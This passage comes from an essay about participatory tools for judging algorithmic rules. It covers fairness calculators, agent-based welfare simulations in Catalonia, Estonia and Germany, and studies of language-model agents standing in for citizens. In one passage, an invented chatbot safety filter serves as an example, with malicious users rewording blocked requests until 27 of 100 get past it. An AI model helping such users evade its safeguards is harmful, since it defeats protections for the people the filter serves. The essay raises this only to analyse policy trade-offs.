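Even so, the game can show players error rates, which a vignette about one defendant can't, because an error rate is measured over a group. The game is journalism, not an experiment, so it provides no data on how many players understood the conflict or what they decided to do about it.

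### A slider for Amsterdam's scan cars

Amsterdam uses cars with cameras to detect parking violations. In *A design approach towards participatory machine learning*, Noothout and van Kemenade describe the Vision Model Macroscope, a calculator for a speculative extension of this system in which the cars would also report trash left on the street. Kars Alfrink, a researcher at TU Delft, conceived the project, and the designers built the prototype in nine days.

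The calculator has one control, a limit on confidence. The detection software gives each suspected piece of trash a score between 0 and 1, and the city receives a report only if the score is above the limit. People have already checked every detection, so the calculator has a record of which ones are right. A summary shows how many reports municipal workers would have to review. Maps of three neighborhoods show what share of the reports are correct and what share of the correct detections reach the city. The camera images appear underneath, with colors that mark each detection as right or wrong and as reported or not.

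The maps show differences that a single total would hide, since one limit can serve one neighborhood well and another badly. The images let people check whether they agree with what the software counts as trash. But the maps include only what the software detected with some degree of confidence, so a neighborhood where it missed a lot of trash could look well served.

The designers intended the tool for groups sitting around a tablet with a facilitator. Alfrink was using it in a field study when they wrote their account, which gives no results. The earlier *Contestable Camera Cars* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2023) identified difficulties that a slider can't remove. Participation has problems of representation, public AI systems need to fit in with existing democratic practices, and cities need more capacity to develop and run these systems responsibly. A group of residents may agree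 on a confidence limit that they all understand and still lack the authority to set it for the neighborhood.

*Agonistic Machine Vision Development*, a graduation project on the same scan cars, used physical pieces on a table instead. The 14 participants in its three sessions felt that they understood the system better afterward, but their average quiz score barely changed, from 7.3 out of 10 before the session to 7.4 after it. The game had several sliders and knobs, some of which had no effect on the results, and this confused people. The test was very small, but it suggests that using a single slider has some merit.

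### How displays change lay views of fairness

People reason about totals even when they aren't given any. Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, surveyed 777 US adults about automated decisions on prison sentences, mortgages, medical insurance and hiring. In one set of questions, participants chose among four systems that ranged from accurate but biased to unbiased but inaccurate. The survey described the systems with words such as "slightly" and "highly" and gave no figures. The share of participants who chose one of the two more accurate systems, and so accepted moderate or strong bias, ranged from 68% for hiring to 80% for prison sentences.

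Some participants reasoned that the system would still be correct for "everyone else", and assumed that the favored group was a small part of the population. A calculator would have replaced that assumption with a count. The bias in the question was also toward brunettes, which probably bothered people less than a racial bias would have. The researchers had also removed the "no preference" answer after a pilot, so participants who favored neither side of the trade-off had to pick a side or skip the question.

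The format of the numbers on the screen can affect people's choices. In a study of 80 people, *Effect of Information Presentation on Fairness Perceptions of Machine Learning Predictors*, van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues found that whether a system's results appeared as text or as a scatterplot significantly affected how fair it seemed. In a larger study, *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?* (2023), Gaba, Kaufman and colleagues had 1,326 participants repeatedly choose between two automated investors. One gave men and women the same return, while the other had a higher average return but favored one gender. Participants picked the fair investor 49.8% of the time when they read the returns as text and 34.8% when they saw bar charts.

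In a second experiment, with 410 people, the difference was small and went the other way, at 41% for text and 43% for bars. Gaba and colleagues warn against comparing the two experiments, because the second used only a few of the returns from the first. A designer therefore can't predict from these results which format will make people more concerned about fairness on a new screen. Changing the colors or turning the bars sideways made little difference.

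Labels had a stronger effect. In a third experiment, with 209 people, 38% of choices went to the fair investor when the chart had no label. A warning that the biased investor was unfair to one gender raised this to 54%. When the researchers falsely attached the same warning to the fair investor, the figure fell to 25%. Many participants evidently relied on the warning over the chart, even though the correct returns were on the screen each time.

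Participants also tended to favor their own interests. In the first experiment, when they invested their own money and the biased investor favored their gender, 17% of men and 26% of women chose the fair investor. When the biased investor favored the other gender, 50% of men and 69% of women chose the fair one. The choices of people who invested for a client of unknown gender depended less on which gender was favored. A calculator for an AI rule could account for this by asking people to choose a threshold before they learn which group they belong to, or by recording their group and reporting each group's answers separately.

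People who use interactive tools to inspect fairness may also not look at or care about what the tool measures. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026), three of five users looked at the overall score first and examined particular measures only if it was low. A good overall score could therefore keep them from finding a group that was doing badly. In *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness* (2022), participants could judge an AI system by whatever seemed relevant to them. They mentioned affordability most often (26%), ahead of equality of opportunity (16%) and individual fairness (15%), so a designer who counted only errors by group would have left out their most common criterion.

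*Explaining Models* (2019) found that explanations of a single decision exposed unfairness specific to that case better than explanations of the whole system did. This supports showing individual images alongside totals, as the Macroscope does.

### Do totals hide rights?

A calculator encourages people to add up gains and losses and choose the best total. Consequentialists, who judge an action only by its results, decide this way. Many people believe that some acts are wrong even when the total is favorable, and that one of these is jailing a person for what a statistical group tends to do. They can say so about a single defendant, but a slider lets them choose only how many people to jail, because every position jails someone, or seems to.

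Some important effects of a rule also can't be expressed as numbers. The COMPAS game points out that people can contest a judge's decision, while the company that makes COMPAS treats its workings as a trade secret. Defendants are equally unable to challenge the score at every threshold, so moving the slider gives players no reason to think about this. Andrew Selbst, a law professor quoted in the game, says that notions of fairness lose "their nuance, their flexibility, their malleability" when somebody turns them into mathematics. *Reclaiming the human dimension in automated urban enforcement services* similarly argues that scan cars gain efficiency but push aside ambiguity, context and the citizen's voice. A broken chair that a resident put on the sidewalk an hour before the collection truck was due might count as a correct detection.

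Designers can build fixed limits into the tool, so that users compare totals only among rules that respect those limits. The German ethics commission on self-driving cars did roughly this when it prohibited distinguishing between people by personal features and offsetting one victim against another, but allowed general programming that reduces the number of injuries. Users can also set their own limits. In *EARN Fairness* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2024), 18 people without AI training explored a credit-rating model and stated how large a difference between groups they would tolerate. The average was about 9 percentage points, which the researchers consider stricter than law and common practice. Answers ranged from zero to 30 points, and two people accepted no difference.

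The participants did not agree on which measure of fairness to limit, either. Three teams then negotiated, and each combined a measure of group fairness with one of individual fairness. One team proposed comparing groups first and using the individual measure when somebody complained. This would restore some of the right to contest a decision, which a slider leaves out. Eight of the 18 participants found the tool mentally demanding, so setting limits is probably too much to ask of people in a five-minute survey.

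Limits also have drawbacks. In the filter example, a rule that the company may never block more than 1% of harmless users lets through 30 more malicious requests than the strict setting does. A calculator can display that number beside the limit. A consequentialist will want to see it, while a defender of rights may object that displaying it makes the right negotiable again. Showing it seems better, since people who keep a limit after seeing this number have made a more informed judgment than people who never saw it.

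Another reply is to show who bears the loss. The filter's 49,995 wrongful refusals could fall on nearly 50,000 people once each, or on about 500 people a hundred times each, perhaps because they write in a dialect that the filter misreads. The total is the same, but the second pattern shuts a group out of the service. The second experiment by Gaba and colleagues suggests that people respond to such differences. One biased investor returned 55% to one gender and 65% to the other, and another returned 35% and 85%. Both average 60%, so they would have looked identical on a screen that showed only averages. Participants chose the fair investor 26% of the time when the alternative was the first biased investor, and 58% of the time when it was the second. This reply does not fully answer the objection, though, because a loss can violate someone's rights even if it is spread evenly.

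The most direct reply is to let people reject the trade. Bigman and Gray's surveys on self-driving cars showed how much an added option can change the result, and many people would probably choose this one. Bosri and colleagues found that participants significantly preferred a human decision-maker to an automated one in three of their four settings. Players of the COMPAS game can already reject the trade, despite the text's claim that there is no solution. Setting the threshold above 10 means that nobody is jailed because of a score. This fully meets the game's two standards of fairness, since it treats equal scores equally and needlessly jails 0% of both groups. A player who thinks that no score can justify detention has a reason to choose it.

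But somebody still has to decide what happens to the defendants. If all of them are released, the calculator can show how many were arrested again. Judges who decide without a score face the same trade-off between needless detention and later arrests, as Hao and Stray point out, and their errors may be larger or more unequal. To compare that option fairly with the others, the calculator would need the judges' error rates, which are hard to estimate because nobody observes what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

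## Agent-based models built with the people affected

A calculator works through a fixed set of cases, so the rule's decisions don't affect which cases come next. The invented chatbot filter wrongly blocked 49,995 harmless requests and missed 10 of the 100 malicious ones, but real users would try again. Suppose that each request came from a different person, that everyone the filter blocks rewords the request and sends it up to twice more, and that the filter is equally accurate each time. A harmless user then stays blocked only if the filter makes three mistakes in a row, which happens to about 125 people. But a malicious user has to get past it only once in three tries, and 27 of the 100 do. In practice, the filter is now much more lenient at the same setting.

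A longer formula could cover this much, but it becomes unmanageable when users learn from one another, because each person's chance of getting through then depends on what everyone else has already tried. An agent-based model simulates each user individually and tracks who has learned what from whom.

Queues are another reason to simulate. Suppose human reviewers can handle 100 appeals a day from blocked users. If 95 arrive each day, people get an answer almost at once. If 120 arrive, the backlog grows by 20 a day, so after a month 600 people are waiting and a new appeal takes six days. A calculator would show only the daily totals, 95 and 120, which look fairly similar.

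Welfare services have queues and people who react, and clients' situation next year depends on the help they get this year. *Agent-based Modeling meets the Capability Approach for Human Development* (2025), for example, describes a planned model in which homeless people, social workers and nonprofits interact, which would let researchers study the combined effects of laws and scarce resources.

Researchers have also involved the people affected. Badham (2019) describes a game and an agent-based model about a conflict over land between crop and cattle farming in Gnith, a community in Senegal. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) argues that such involvement should be required. It mainly addresses simulations with LLM agents, but its conditions make sense for simpler models too. Affected people should help choose the scenarios, the outcomes to measure and the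 assumptions about behavior before anyone builds the model. Before the results inform policy, they should also get a plain account of what the model can't capture and a formal chance to contest the interpretation. One reason to involve them is that people who know a service from experience may notice errors that technical reviewers miss.

### AI FORA

The project Artificial Intelligence for Assessment (AI FORA) studied how AI is used, or might be used, to decide who receives welfare services in Spain, Estonia, Germany, Iran, India, Nigeria, Ukraine, China and the United States. The project's first book, *Participatory Artificial Intelligence in Public Social Services* (Ahrweiler, 2025), explains why choosing recipients can't be a purely technical matter. Welfare services never have enough for every applicant, so any method of selection favors some people and excludes others. Countries also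 disagree about who is needy or deserving, so an algorithm that seems fair in one country may not seem fair in another.

*Participatory Modelling and Simulation to Improve AI-based Public Social Services* (Ahrweiler and Gilbert, 2026) describes a cycle that begins with a workshop where participants map how a service currently assesses people. Modelers turn the map into a first set of rules, Ruleset 1, and build an agent-based model that applies it. Social workers, officials and others then play a serious game based on the model and propose changes, which become Ruleset 2. The modelers run the new rules and show the participants the results, and the participants can revise the rules again.

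Once the rules are settled, the researchers apply them to a synthetic population, an invented set of people that statistically matches the real population. They use the results to train an AI tool that advises social workers, and ask the participants to review its output. Most such tools learn from past decisions, including biased ones, but this one would learn from rules that people had discussed and agreed on. The idea is attractive, though any flaws in the agreed rules would carry over to the tool.

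Martha Bicket, who worked on the models at the University of Surrey, reviews the Spanish, Estonian and German cases in a chapter of Ahrweiler and Gilbert. Only the Spanish team completed every step. The Estonian team had trouble reaching people who work in the field, and the German team never used its model for a game.

### The Catalan model

The Spanish case concerns the Self-Sufficiency Matrix, a questionnaire that some municipalities in Catalonia have tried out to identify people with complex needs. Social workers rate a person in 13 areas of life. The regional government adapted it from Dutch and American versions, partly to make social workers' decisions less subjective. The matrix involves no AI, but an AI system could easily take over the scoring.

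The model has 20 applicants, five clerks and 100 rounds, each representing a day. It reduces the 13 areas to six: household income, accommodation, employment and training, mental health, physical health, and number of dependents. Applicants score from 1 to 5 in each area, for a total of 6 to 30. A high score must mean great need, because the model pays applicants with the highest totals first and lowers an applicant's score when they get help, although the chapter describes a 5 as high self-sufficiency. For income and dependents, the score depends on how an applicant compares with the other 19, so the same family could look needy in one group and comfortable in another.

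At the start of a round, anyone who scores 2 or less in all six areas stays home. The model assigns the rest to clerks at random, and the clerks assess them with the ruleset. The model then pays the successful applicants in order of need, starting with the highest total score. Each person receives an amount equal to their total, until the budget runs out.

The scores then change:

- If an applicant received support, one of the six scores falls by 1.
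- If an applicant received none, one score rises by 1, and so does every score that was already 4 or more.
- Every applicant also has a 10% chance that one score rises by 1 and a 10% chance that one falls by 1.
- If anyone's total is above a critical level, the next round's budget changes, but that person's needs do not improve. Presumably this stands for the cost of emergencies.

The run ends early if a round begins with no money.

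These rules determine how many people the service has to help to keep things from getting worse. Let s be the share of applicants who get support, and k the average number of points by which an applicant without support gets worse. The random changes roughly cancel out, so total need stays level when:

s × 1 = (1 − s) × k, or s = k / (1 + k)

If nobody has a score of 4 or more, k is 1 and the service must help half of the applicants. If many people have several 4s and k rises to 3, it must help three-quarters of them, and each person costs more to help. A service that falls behind will therefore have more and more trouble catching up, which a calculator with a fixed list of applicants would not show.

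### One round by hand

In an invented example that ignores the random changes, four applicants need 24, 20, 18 and 15, and the service has a budget of 53 and makes no part payments. If it helps the neediest first, it pays 24 and 20, and the remaining 9 is too little for either of the others, so it helps two people. If it starts with the smallest needs, it pays 15, 18 and 20, which uses the whole budget and helps three.

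What happens next depends on the six scores that make up each total, although three looks better than two by arithmetic alone. Suppose the person with 24 has a 4 in every area, and the people with 18 and 15 have no score above 3.

| Need before the round | Need afterward, neediest first | Need afterward, cheapest first |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 23 | 30 |
| 20 | 19 | 19 |
| 18 | 19 | 17 |
| 15 | 16 | 14 |
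| Total: 77 | Total: 77 | Total: 80 |

When the service helps the neediest first, the two people left out each get worse by one point and total need stays the same. When it helps the cheapest first, only one person is left out, but all six of that person's scores go from 4 to 5. Total need rises, even though the service helps more people.

The difference grows in the next round. Suppose a total of 28 or more is critical, and each critical case takes its own total out of the next budget. Under the cheapest-first order, one person's total is 30, so the service has only 23 left. It can pay for the applicant who now needs 14, but not for anyone else. Under the other order nobody is critical, so the service still has 53 and can again help two people. After two rounds, the service has made four payments under either order, but the cheapest-first order has also produced a critical case that will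 keep draining the budget.

Helping the neediest first does not always work best. With the same totals and the same budget, the cheapest-first order does better if the person with 24 has three 5s and three 3s. The 5s can't get worse because 5 is the maximum. If one of the 3s rises to 4, that person goes from 24 to 25, total need falls to 75, and there is no emergency.

The ranking of the two payment orders therefore depends heavily on one assumption, that serious problems worsen faster than mild ones until they reach the top of the scale. This may well be true of untreated illness or debt, but the chapter gives no data for it. A participant who sees only a curve of total need would probably attribute the result to the payment order. Participants should be able to change this assumption as easily as the rule.

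Using total need as the measure is also open to dispute. Some believe the person with 24 should be helped first, whatever happens to the total. Others would want to count the people helped.

### The published comparison

The Catalan chapter reports that the revised rules worked far better than the original ones. It shows scores for 12 applicants before and after one round. Eight got worse and four improved under the original rules (Ruleset 1), while all 12 improved under the revised rules (Ruleset 2), which the chapter calls "a highly effective intervention".

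The table does not support that conclusion, because the applicants did not start with the same scores under the two rulesets. Nine of the 12 had different starting scores. The total score rose from 29 to 33 under Ruleset 1 and fell from 35 to 23 under Ruleset 2. The Ruleset 2 group started with more need, so it was not simply an easier group, but nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from the rules.

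A bigger problem is that the chapter gives no budget for either round. Every score in the table changes by exactly one point, which is what would happen if four of the 12 applicants received support under Ruleset 1 and all 12 under Ruleset 2. A better rule can change who gets a limited sum of money, but it can't easily pay three times as many people from the same sum unless the first rule left a lot of it unspent. The chapter also doesn't list the changes that turned Ruleset 1 into Ruleset 2. The scores are puzzling too, because they run from 1 to 4 and so can't be totals, which start at 6.

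The researchers could easily make the comparison fair by giving both rulesets the same 20 applicants, budget and sequence of random events, running each for 100 rounds, and repeating this a thousand times with different applicants. If Ruleset 2 still did better, people could reasonably credit the rules. Any public simulation that offers a choice between two AI rules needs this check, because users will assume that the only difference between two runs is the setting they changed.

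### What the social workers discovered

In the May 2023 workshop, social workers had to divide a limited budget among invented applicants, many with several problems at once. In the early rounds they reached very different decisions about identical profiles, although they shared a commitment to fairness and used the same matrix, which was supposed to reduce this kind of variation. The chapter does not report how large the differences were.

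The participants also found that they regularly relied on criteria that the matrix leaves out, and they debated whether to add these criteria or stop using them. An AI system that scored people with the matrix would have ignored these criteria, settling the question without anyone noticing. The group agreed that agencies need a common way of interpreting the matrix to address the differences in scoring, and that training with example cases could help develop one.

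The inconsistency must have come from the people playing the game, since the simulated clerks all follow a predefined ruleset, but the chapter gives the agent-based model some of the credit for revealing it. A vignette survey that sent the same ten profiles to a hundred social workers could also have found the inconsistency, and could have measured it. Unlike a survey, the workshop let the people who disagreed discuss their reasons and decide what to do.

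The model also helped the team check that the rules were complete and try out the game before the workshop. According to Bicket, building it led the team to separate need from critical need, so that the model would reflect what happens to people who receive no support.

Most of the people whom the Catalan researchers consulted were frontline social workers and officials. They know the service well and an AI tool would change their work, but they wouldn't lose support if the rule were bad. AI FORA tried to include vulnerable groups, and held meetings for them in Benedictine monasteries that it called "Safe Spaces". Still, by the standard of *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, a model of welfare needs substantial input from welfare applicants, who might have been able to tell the researchers how quickly problems get worse without help.

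### Students as job seekers in Estonia

The Estonian team built its game around career counseling for the unemployed. It loosely based the game's algorithm on a tool that the country's unemployment insurance fund uses to estimate how much support a client needs, though few details of the real tool were available. In October 2024, 18 master's students at the University of Tartu played for four hours, 15 as clients and three as consultants. Some of the clients had serious health problems or several dependents in their profiles, circumstances that the real tool has trouble assessing.

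The algorithm gave one point for each year of work experience, three for fluent Estonian, one for each additional language, three for a driver's license, and one, three or five for education. Clients with more than 20 points were green, those with 10 to 20 were yellow, and those with fewer than 10 were red. The students didn't know these rules in the first round. The researchers then revealed the algorithm, and the whole group had to agree on any changes. The students could make up to two changes in the second round and as many as they liked in the third, but only from a list of four that the researchers had prepared.

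One option on the list was to limit the points for experience. Under the original rule, someone with 17 years in one job, fluent Estonian, a basic education and no license gets 21 points and is green. Under the revised rule, more than ten years of experience is worth five points, and the cutoffs fall to 10 and 5. The same person now gets 9 points and is yellow. This fits a complaint by one student, who thought it wrong to assume that someone with many years in the same position would quickly find another.

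Another option let consultants subtract up to ten points for poor health at their discretion. Someone with 11 points under the revised cutoffs could stay green with one consultant and drop to red with another. Clients with the same profile did get different results, as in Catalonia.

The researchers also noticed that as the algorithm took account of more personal circumstances, the students who played clients talked more about their own profile's needs and less about how to distribute support fairly among everyone. In any tool meant to elicit judgments about rules, details and role-play may draw people back toward judging a single case, especially their own.

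The game also gave the students little reason to think about aggregate effects. Clients received a written description of their result without the score, and the team finished the final version of its agent-based model a month after the game. The students apparently revised the algorithm without seeing what it would do to a simulated population. They suggested ideas that were not on the list, such as an algorithm that chooses each question based on earlier answers. They also worried that people who understood the scoring could learn to trick it.

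None of the students had used the unemployment service, and the researchers did no statistical analysis. The study can help researchers decide what to measure in a future experiment, but it can't show that the game improved anyone's judgment. In an earlier AI FORA game, 13 players could propose and vote on changes to a job-assignment algorithm during play. *Sequence Pattern Mining for Citizens Behaviour Learning in Fair-Purpose Social Games* (López, Campdepadros and Sabater, 2023) analyzed only the players' actions and left the proposals for later work.

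### The asylum process in Germany

The German model follows asylum seekers through registration, a hearing, a decision and a possible appeal. The researchers interviewed refugees and held sessions with nine professionals who advise them. The professionals worked in four small groups, and each group imagined what could go wrong for a fictional refugee.

Interpretation is one of the things that can go wrong. In the model, an applicant with a good interpreter has a 90% chance of moving on from the hearing in each round, compared with 30% for an applicant with a bad interpreter and 10% for one with none. The average stay at this stage is therefore about one, three or ten rounds, respectively. These probabilities are the modelers' assumptions, but they show how a single disadvantage can cause a long delay even when no one decides to delay the applicant.

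The team then varied the workload at which staff become overwhelmed, running the model 1,000 times at each of four settings. At the three lower settings, 55% to 56% of appeals succeeded. At the highest, which represents the best-equipped office, just under 50% succeeded. About two-thirds of all applicants appealed at the lower settings, and fewer did at the highest.

The direction of this result follows from the model's assumptions. The modelers assumed that a case handled by an overloaded official has a 70% chance of leading to an appeal, and that the appeal has a 70% chance of succeeding, so appeals and successes have to fall if fewer officials are overloaded. The runs add an estimate of how much relief is necessary. In the model, raising the limit from 5 to 15 made almost no difference, and only the last step had a noticeable effect. Finding out whether German offices have a similar tipping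 point would require real data.

The researchers also followed two of the 135 simulated applicants and turned their histories into short stories, using material from the interviews. One, a Syrian with incomplete papers, is rejected and loses his appeal. The other, an Iranian woman, does not dare to tell everything at her hearing and is rejected. She then obtains documents and legal advice, and wins permission to stay. Stories like these may be a good way to show individual cases alongside totals, since the same model can produce both. But the team chose these two partly because they had appealed, so they are not typical of the 135.

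The German chapter concludes that AI would probably make asylum decisions harder to understand and blur who is responsible for them. This is plausible, but it rests on the literature and the experts' views, not on the simulation. The modelers deliberately left out the dialect-recognition software that the asylum office already uses, because too little is known about how it affects decisions. One expert said an applicant should always appeal a rejection that relied on such software. Policymakers evaluated a simplified version of the model, but the team did not check the model with the people who had taken part and had no input from the officials who make the decisions. Bicket thinks the model is useful at best for exploring the kinds of problems that can arise in such a system.

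### Do people learn from building a model?

The AI FORA cases show that people will work with these models and raise good objections. The cases had no control groups, so they can't show whether participants made better judgments than they would have after a good discussion or reading a leaflet. The older field of group model building has studied this question for longer. In group model building, a facilitator helps a group, usually managers or officials, draw or compute a model of a problem they share. These are usually system dynamics models, which describe totals and feedback loops rather than simulating individuals.

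*Group Model Building*, a 1999 review by Rouwette, Vennix and van Mullekom, collected 81 cases. The reviewers recorded what each report said about participants' reactions, insight, commitment and behavior, communication and consensus in the group, and organizational changes and their results. They also classified each evaluation's design, from randomized experiments with control groups to case studies. Most reports were descriptive, and only a small subset measured results with questionnaires or similar instruments. One report coded as evidence of insight says that "star shells of insight burst around us". Few reported negative results, which the reviewers took as a sign of bias. *Group model building effectiveness* (2002) covered 107 cases and noted that researchers still reported and assessed them in widely different ways.

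Rouwette and colleagues also cite a 1990 study in which people who took part in a computer simulation knew more about the problem afterward, but so did a control group that used a traditional approach, and the two groups did about equally well. Without the control group, the simulation would have been credited with all of the improvement. In another study they cite, people added new ideas to their picture of an economic problem after a simulation, but the picture remained very simple compared with an expert's.

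The evidence has improved since then. In *Recent evidence on the effectiveness of group model building*, Scott, Cavana and Cameron (2016) found at least 45 quantitative studies. Some were controlled experiments, while others only observed participants or compared them before and after. Scott and colleagues conclude that participants learn, and they found some evidence that group model building supports communication and consensus better than ordinary facilitation. But nobody had compared it with other structured methods for working through a problem, and there was little evidence about which tools work best in which situation. They recommend studying several cases at a time, in real settings, with more objective measures than surveys.

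*Assessing the efficacy of a group model building workshop* (2020) compares what several community workshops produced with interviews that the participants had given beforehand. Many other studies rely on what participants say about the workshops. *Is Group Model Building worthwhile?* describes a well-designed experiment with 13 groups that built models and 13 that did not, but it compared the groups' perceptions. People who have built something together may well feel that they decided wisely even if they did not. In public health, *Participatory systems mapping* (2025) notes that researchers still have a limited understanding of how such methods work in practice.

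The finding on learning bears on the first of the five tests for judgments about AI rules, whether people are informed. There is also a little evidence on stability. Scott, Cavana and Cameron (2014), in *Mechanisms for Understanding Mental Model Change in Group Model Building*, studied workshops where later evaluations suggested a lasting change in how participants understood the problem. Such a change would probably help people form stable opinions about a rule, though the two are not the same.

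Learning is the best-supported benefit and consensus is second, but consensus is not one of the five tests. A group can agree on a bad rule, or agree because its most confident member built most of the model. Researchers who measure consensus should also ask members separately what they think, and ask again some weeks later.

Better decisions are much harder to demonstrate. An organization that adopts a group's plan and prospers might have prospered anyway, and it can't go back and try a different plan. A model of an AI rule would be easier to evaluate, because a company could apply two rules to similar groups of users and compare the results with what each group of participants had predicted.

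The evidence also comes from people who helped to build a model. A workshop has room for perhaps 20 people, but a chatbot's rule may affect millions, and nearly all of them would receive the finished model and could only change its settings. Rouwette and colleagues left such cases out of their review because, in their view, people participate in modeling only if they can change the model's structure. Someone using the Catalan model can move a slider to see what happens when the budget grows, but only someone who helped to write the update rules would have had a chance to ask why a person with six serious problems gets worse so much faster than a person with three.

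## Simulated people generated by language models

The Catalan modelers wrote every behavior of their simulated applicants by hand. With LLM agents, a modeler instead describes a person and a situation in ordinary words, and the language model generates what that person does next. Agents can then react to things that are hard to put in a formula, such as the tone of an announcement. But the assumptions about behavior are inside the language model, where a participant can't read them or change them with a slider.

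### From a profile to a total

*WhatIf* (Li, Shirado and colleagues, 2026) simulates the evacuation of a university's outdoor graduation ceremony with 12,278 agents. Each agent has a profile, and many belong to a family or other group. When something changes near an agent, the program sends the language model a text description of who is close by, any threats, and which exits the agent can reach, along with a short memory of recent messages. The model returns a destination, a reason and sometimes a message to the group. Conventional code then moves the agent, slows it down in crowds and spreads the fire. A round usually takes a second or two because the program consults the model only about agents whose situation has changed. Users can watch running totals of how many people have left through each exit and how many have died.

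Those totals depend on ordinary modeling assumptions as well as on the language model. For example, agents near a staff member who is directing people respond half the time, and the chance of a stampede is not based on measured frequencies.

Simulating an opinion takes fewer steps. The program gives the language model a profile, an issue, two positions and a transcript of any discussion so far, and asks it to pick a position. The program repeats this for every profile and counts the answers.

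Researchers could apply the same method to a chatbot's rule. One agent might be a nurse who remembers two earlier refusals and has just had a question about overdoses refused. The language model would simulate whether she rewords the question, asks a colleague or gives up. Running ten thousand such agents would produce an estimate of how many people the rule drives away.

Designers use these agents for three purposes. Some designers populate a simulated society with them to estimate what a rule would do. *PolicySim* (2026), for instance, describes a sandbox for testing a social media platform's intervention policies before the platform adopts them. Others have agents stand in for the public to estimate what people would think of a rule. Agents can also suggest arguments or overlooked problems, which people then check. Each purpose needs its own evidence, because an agent that is useless as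 a stand-in for the public could still point out a real problem.

### Five planners and a stadium

Li and colleagues tested WhatIf with five emergency planners from one university, who had 3 to 18 years of experience. Each planner followed a guided tornado scenario for 30 minutes, then spent 45 minutes working out a response to an active shooter. They could post police and staff, block or add exits, rewrite announcements, and ask any agent why it had done something. They could also return to an earlier moment and try a different plan. In these individual sessions, the planners ran 14 simulations and made 259 changes. Three of them then worked on the shooter scenario together for 40 minutes.

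One planner noticed agents with accessibility needs crossing the entire stadium during the shooting because only one exit had a ramp. The team had not raised this in its earlier tabletop exercises, in which planners talk through an emergency. Another planner watched agents ignore an announcement and head for an exit near a fire, and realized he had been assuming people would do as they were told. The group also debated whether to send any announcement during a shooting.

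The discovery about the ramp, for example, does not depend on the agents' realism, because anyone can confirm it by looking at a map of the stadium. The group's joint run was among the best in the study, with the fewest deaths, but this is reassuring only if real crowds would behave as the agents did. The planners had reason to doubt that. During the shooting, agents gathered in orderly formations, and a planner who interviewed them found that each group was reaching an agreement before it moved. Another planner complained that the agents' answers were too much alike.

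Nobody checked the results against a real stadium evacuation, and there was no comparison group, so the planners might also have found the missing ramp by spending another two hours with a map. Li and colleagues state that the system is not meant to produce calibrated forecasts. The planners also had the experience to recognize implausible behavior. Members of the public could probably recognize implausible reactions to a chatbot's refusal, since they know how they react to one, but not implausible behavior by simulated people whose lives are very different from theirs.

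### Can agents stand in for the public?

Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) asked in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* whether agents could replace the people in an opinion survey or a deliberation. They first had agents with 640 invented Korean profiles answer eight policy questions from two national surveys, with each question reduced to two positions. With their main model, GPT-6-sol, nearly all the agents preferred flexible work for parents to higher parental leave benefits, compared with 61% of real respondents. The average gap between agents and real respondents over the eight questions was 31 percentage points. In 110 comparisons between demographic groups, the agents matched the direction of the real difference 49 times and reversed it 51 times.

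Richer profiles did not narrow the gap, which was 30 points when an agent had only a sex, age, education and region, and 31 when it also had a full life story. The agents' answers were also too uniform. On three questions with eight or nine options, two real people who shared those four characteristics chose the same top two options 4% to 8% of the time, while two agents did so 46% to 47% of the time.

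Jang and colleagues then simulated a real deliberation. In 2017, a panel of South Korean citizens considered whether the country should resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The panel answered surveys before receiving any information, after presentations and study materials, and after a three-day session. For each of six language models, the researchers built 498 agents from the records of real respondents, using their age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents answered the question, read short summaries of both sides, and debated in groups of six for three rounds. The table gives the percentage who wanted to resume construction, among those who chose a side.

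| | Before information | After information | After debate | After monologue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

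The real panel favored resuming construction, but all six simulated panels ended up against it. A guess that the real panel's first answers would not change would have missed the final result by 2.2 points, while the most accurate simulated debate missed it by 10.1. The guess was somewhat lucky, because more than a third of the real panel started undecided and could have moved to either side, but a simulation less accurate than that guess is of little use as a forecast.

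The comparison is not entirely fair, because the real session had expert presentations, questions and moderators, while the agents had two summaries of about 340 Korean characters each. The short summaries can't explain the errors in the first column, though, because the agents had read nothing at that point.

### Agents that never heard each other

The agents could reach an accurate final percentage without taking in anything the others wrote, so accuracy alone would not show that they had deliberated. To check this, Jang and colleagues used a control called a sealed monologue, in which the same agents speak for the same number of rounds but each sees only its own earlier statements. If discussion changes the agents' positions, the sealed agents' final positions should differ from those of the agents who read one another's statements.

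Simulated people mostly ended up with similar views whether they debated each other or gave sealed monologues. The clearest evidence comes from separate debates on the Korean survey questions, in groups that began with three agents on each side. On whether to put the environment ahead of economic growth, GPT-6-sol's groups finished with an average of 5.70 of six agents on the environmental side, both after debates and after sealed monologues. Across all the questions, the average difference between debate and monologue was statistically within half an agent per group for five of the six models. In the Shin-Kori test, debate and monologue differed by at most 9 percentage points.

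The agents' own writing seems to have moved them more than other agents' writing did, although Jang and colleagues did not establish why. When agents answered the survey again without writing anything in between, groups stayed close to an even split. This is easy to miss in the debate transcripts, where agents often changed sides and replied courteously to one another's points, so they appear to be persuading each other. Averages can still hide some influence between agents. Individual groups did differ slightly more between debate and monologue than between two runs of the same monologue, mostly on the one question that divided the agents.

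Another test supports the same conclusion. The researchers showed each Shin-Kori agent an argument against its current position and varied only the label saying where the argument came from. With GPT-6-sol, 93% of agents switched sides when the argument was labeled as their own last turn, 75% when it had no label, 34% when it was attributed to an expert, and 18% when it was attributed to another participant.

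Jang and colleagues suggest using simulated debates to collect arguments for people to read. This seems more promising, since GPT-6-sol's agents gave an average of 2.3 distinct reasons in their first turn and 4.1 over a whole debate. It is still untested because the available surveys record people's opinions but not their arguments. Agents this uniform could also miss the concerns of an unusual minority, so a missing objection doesn't show that nobody holds it.

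### Agents that speak for real people

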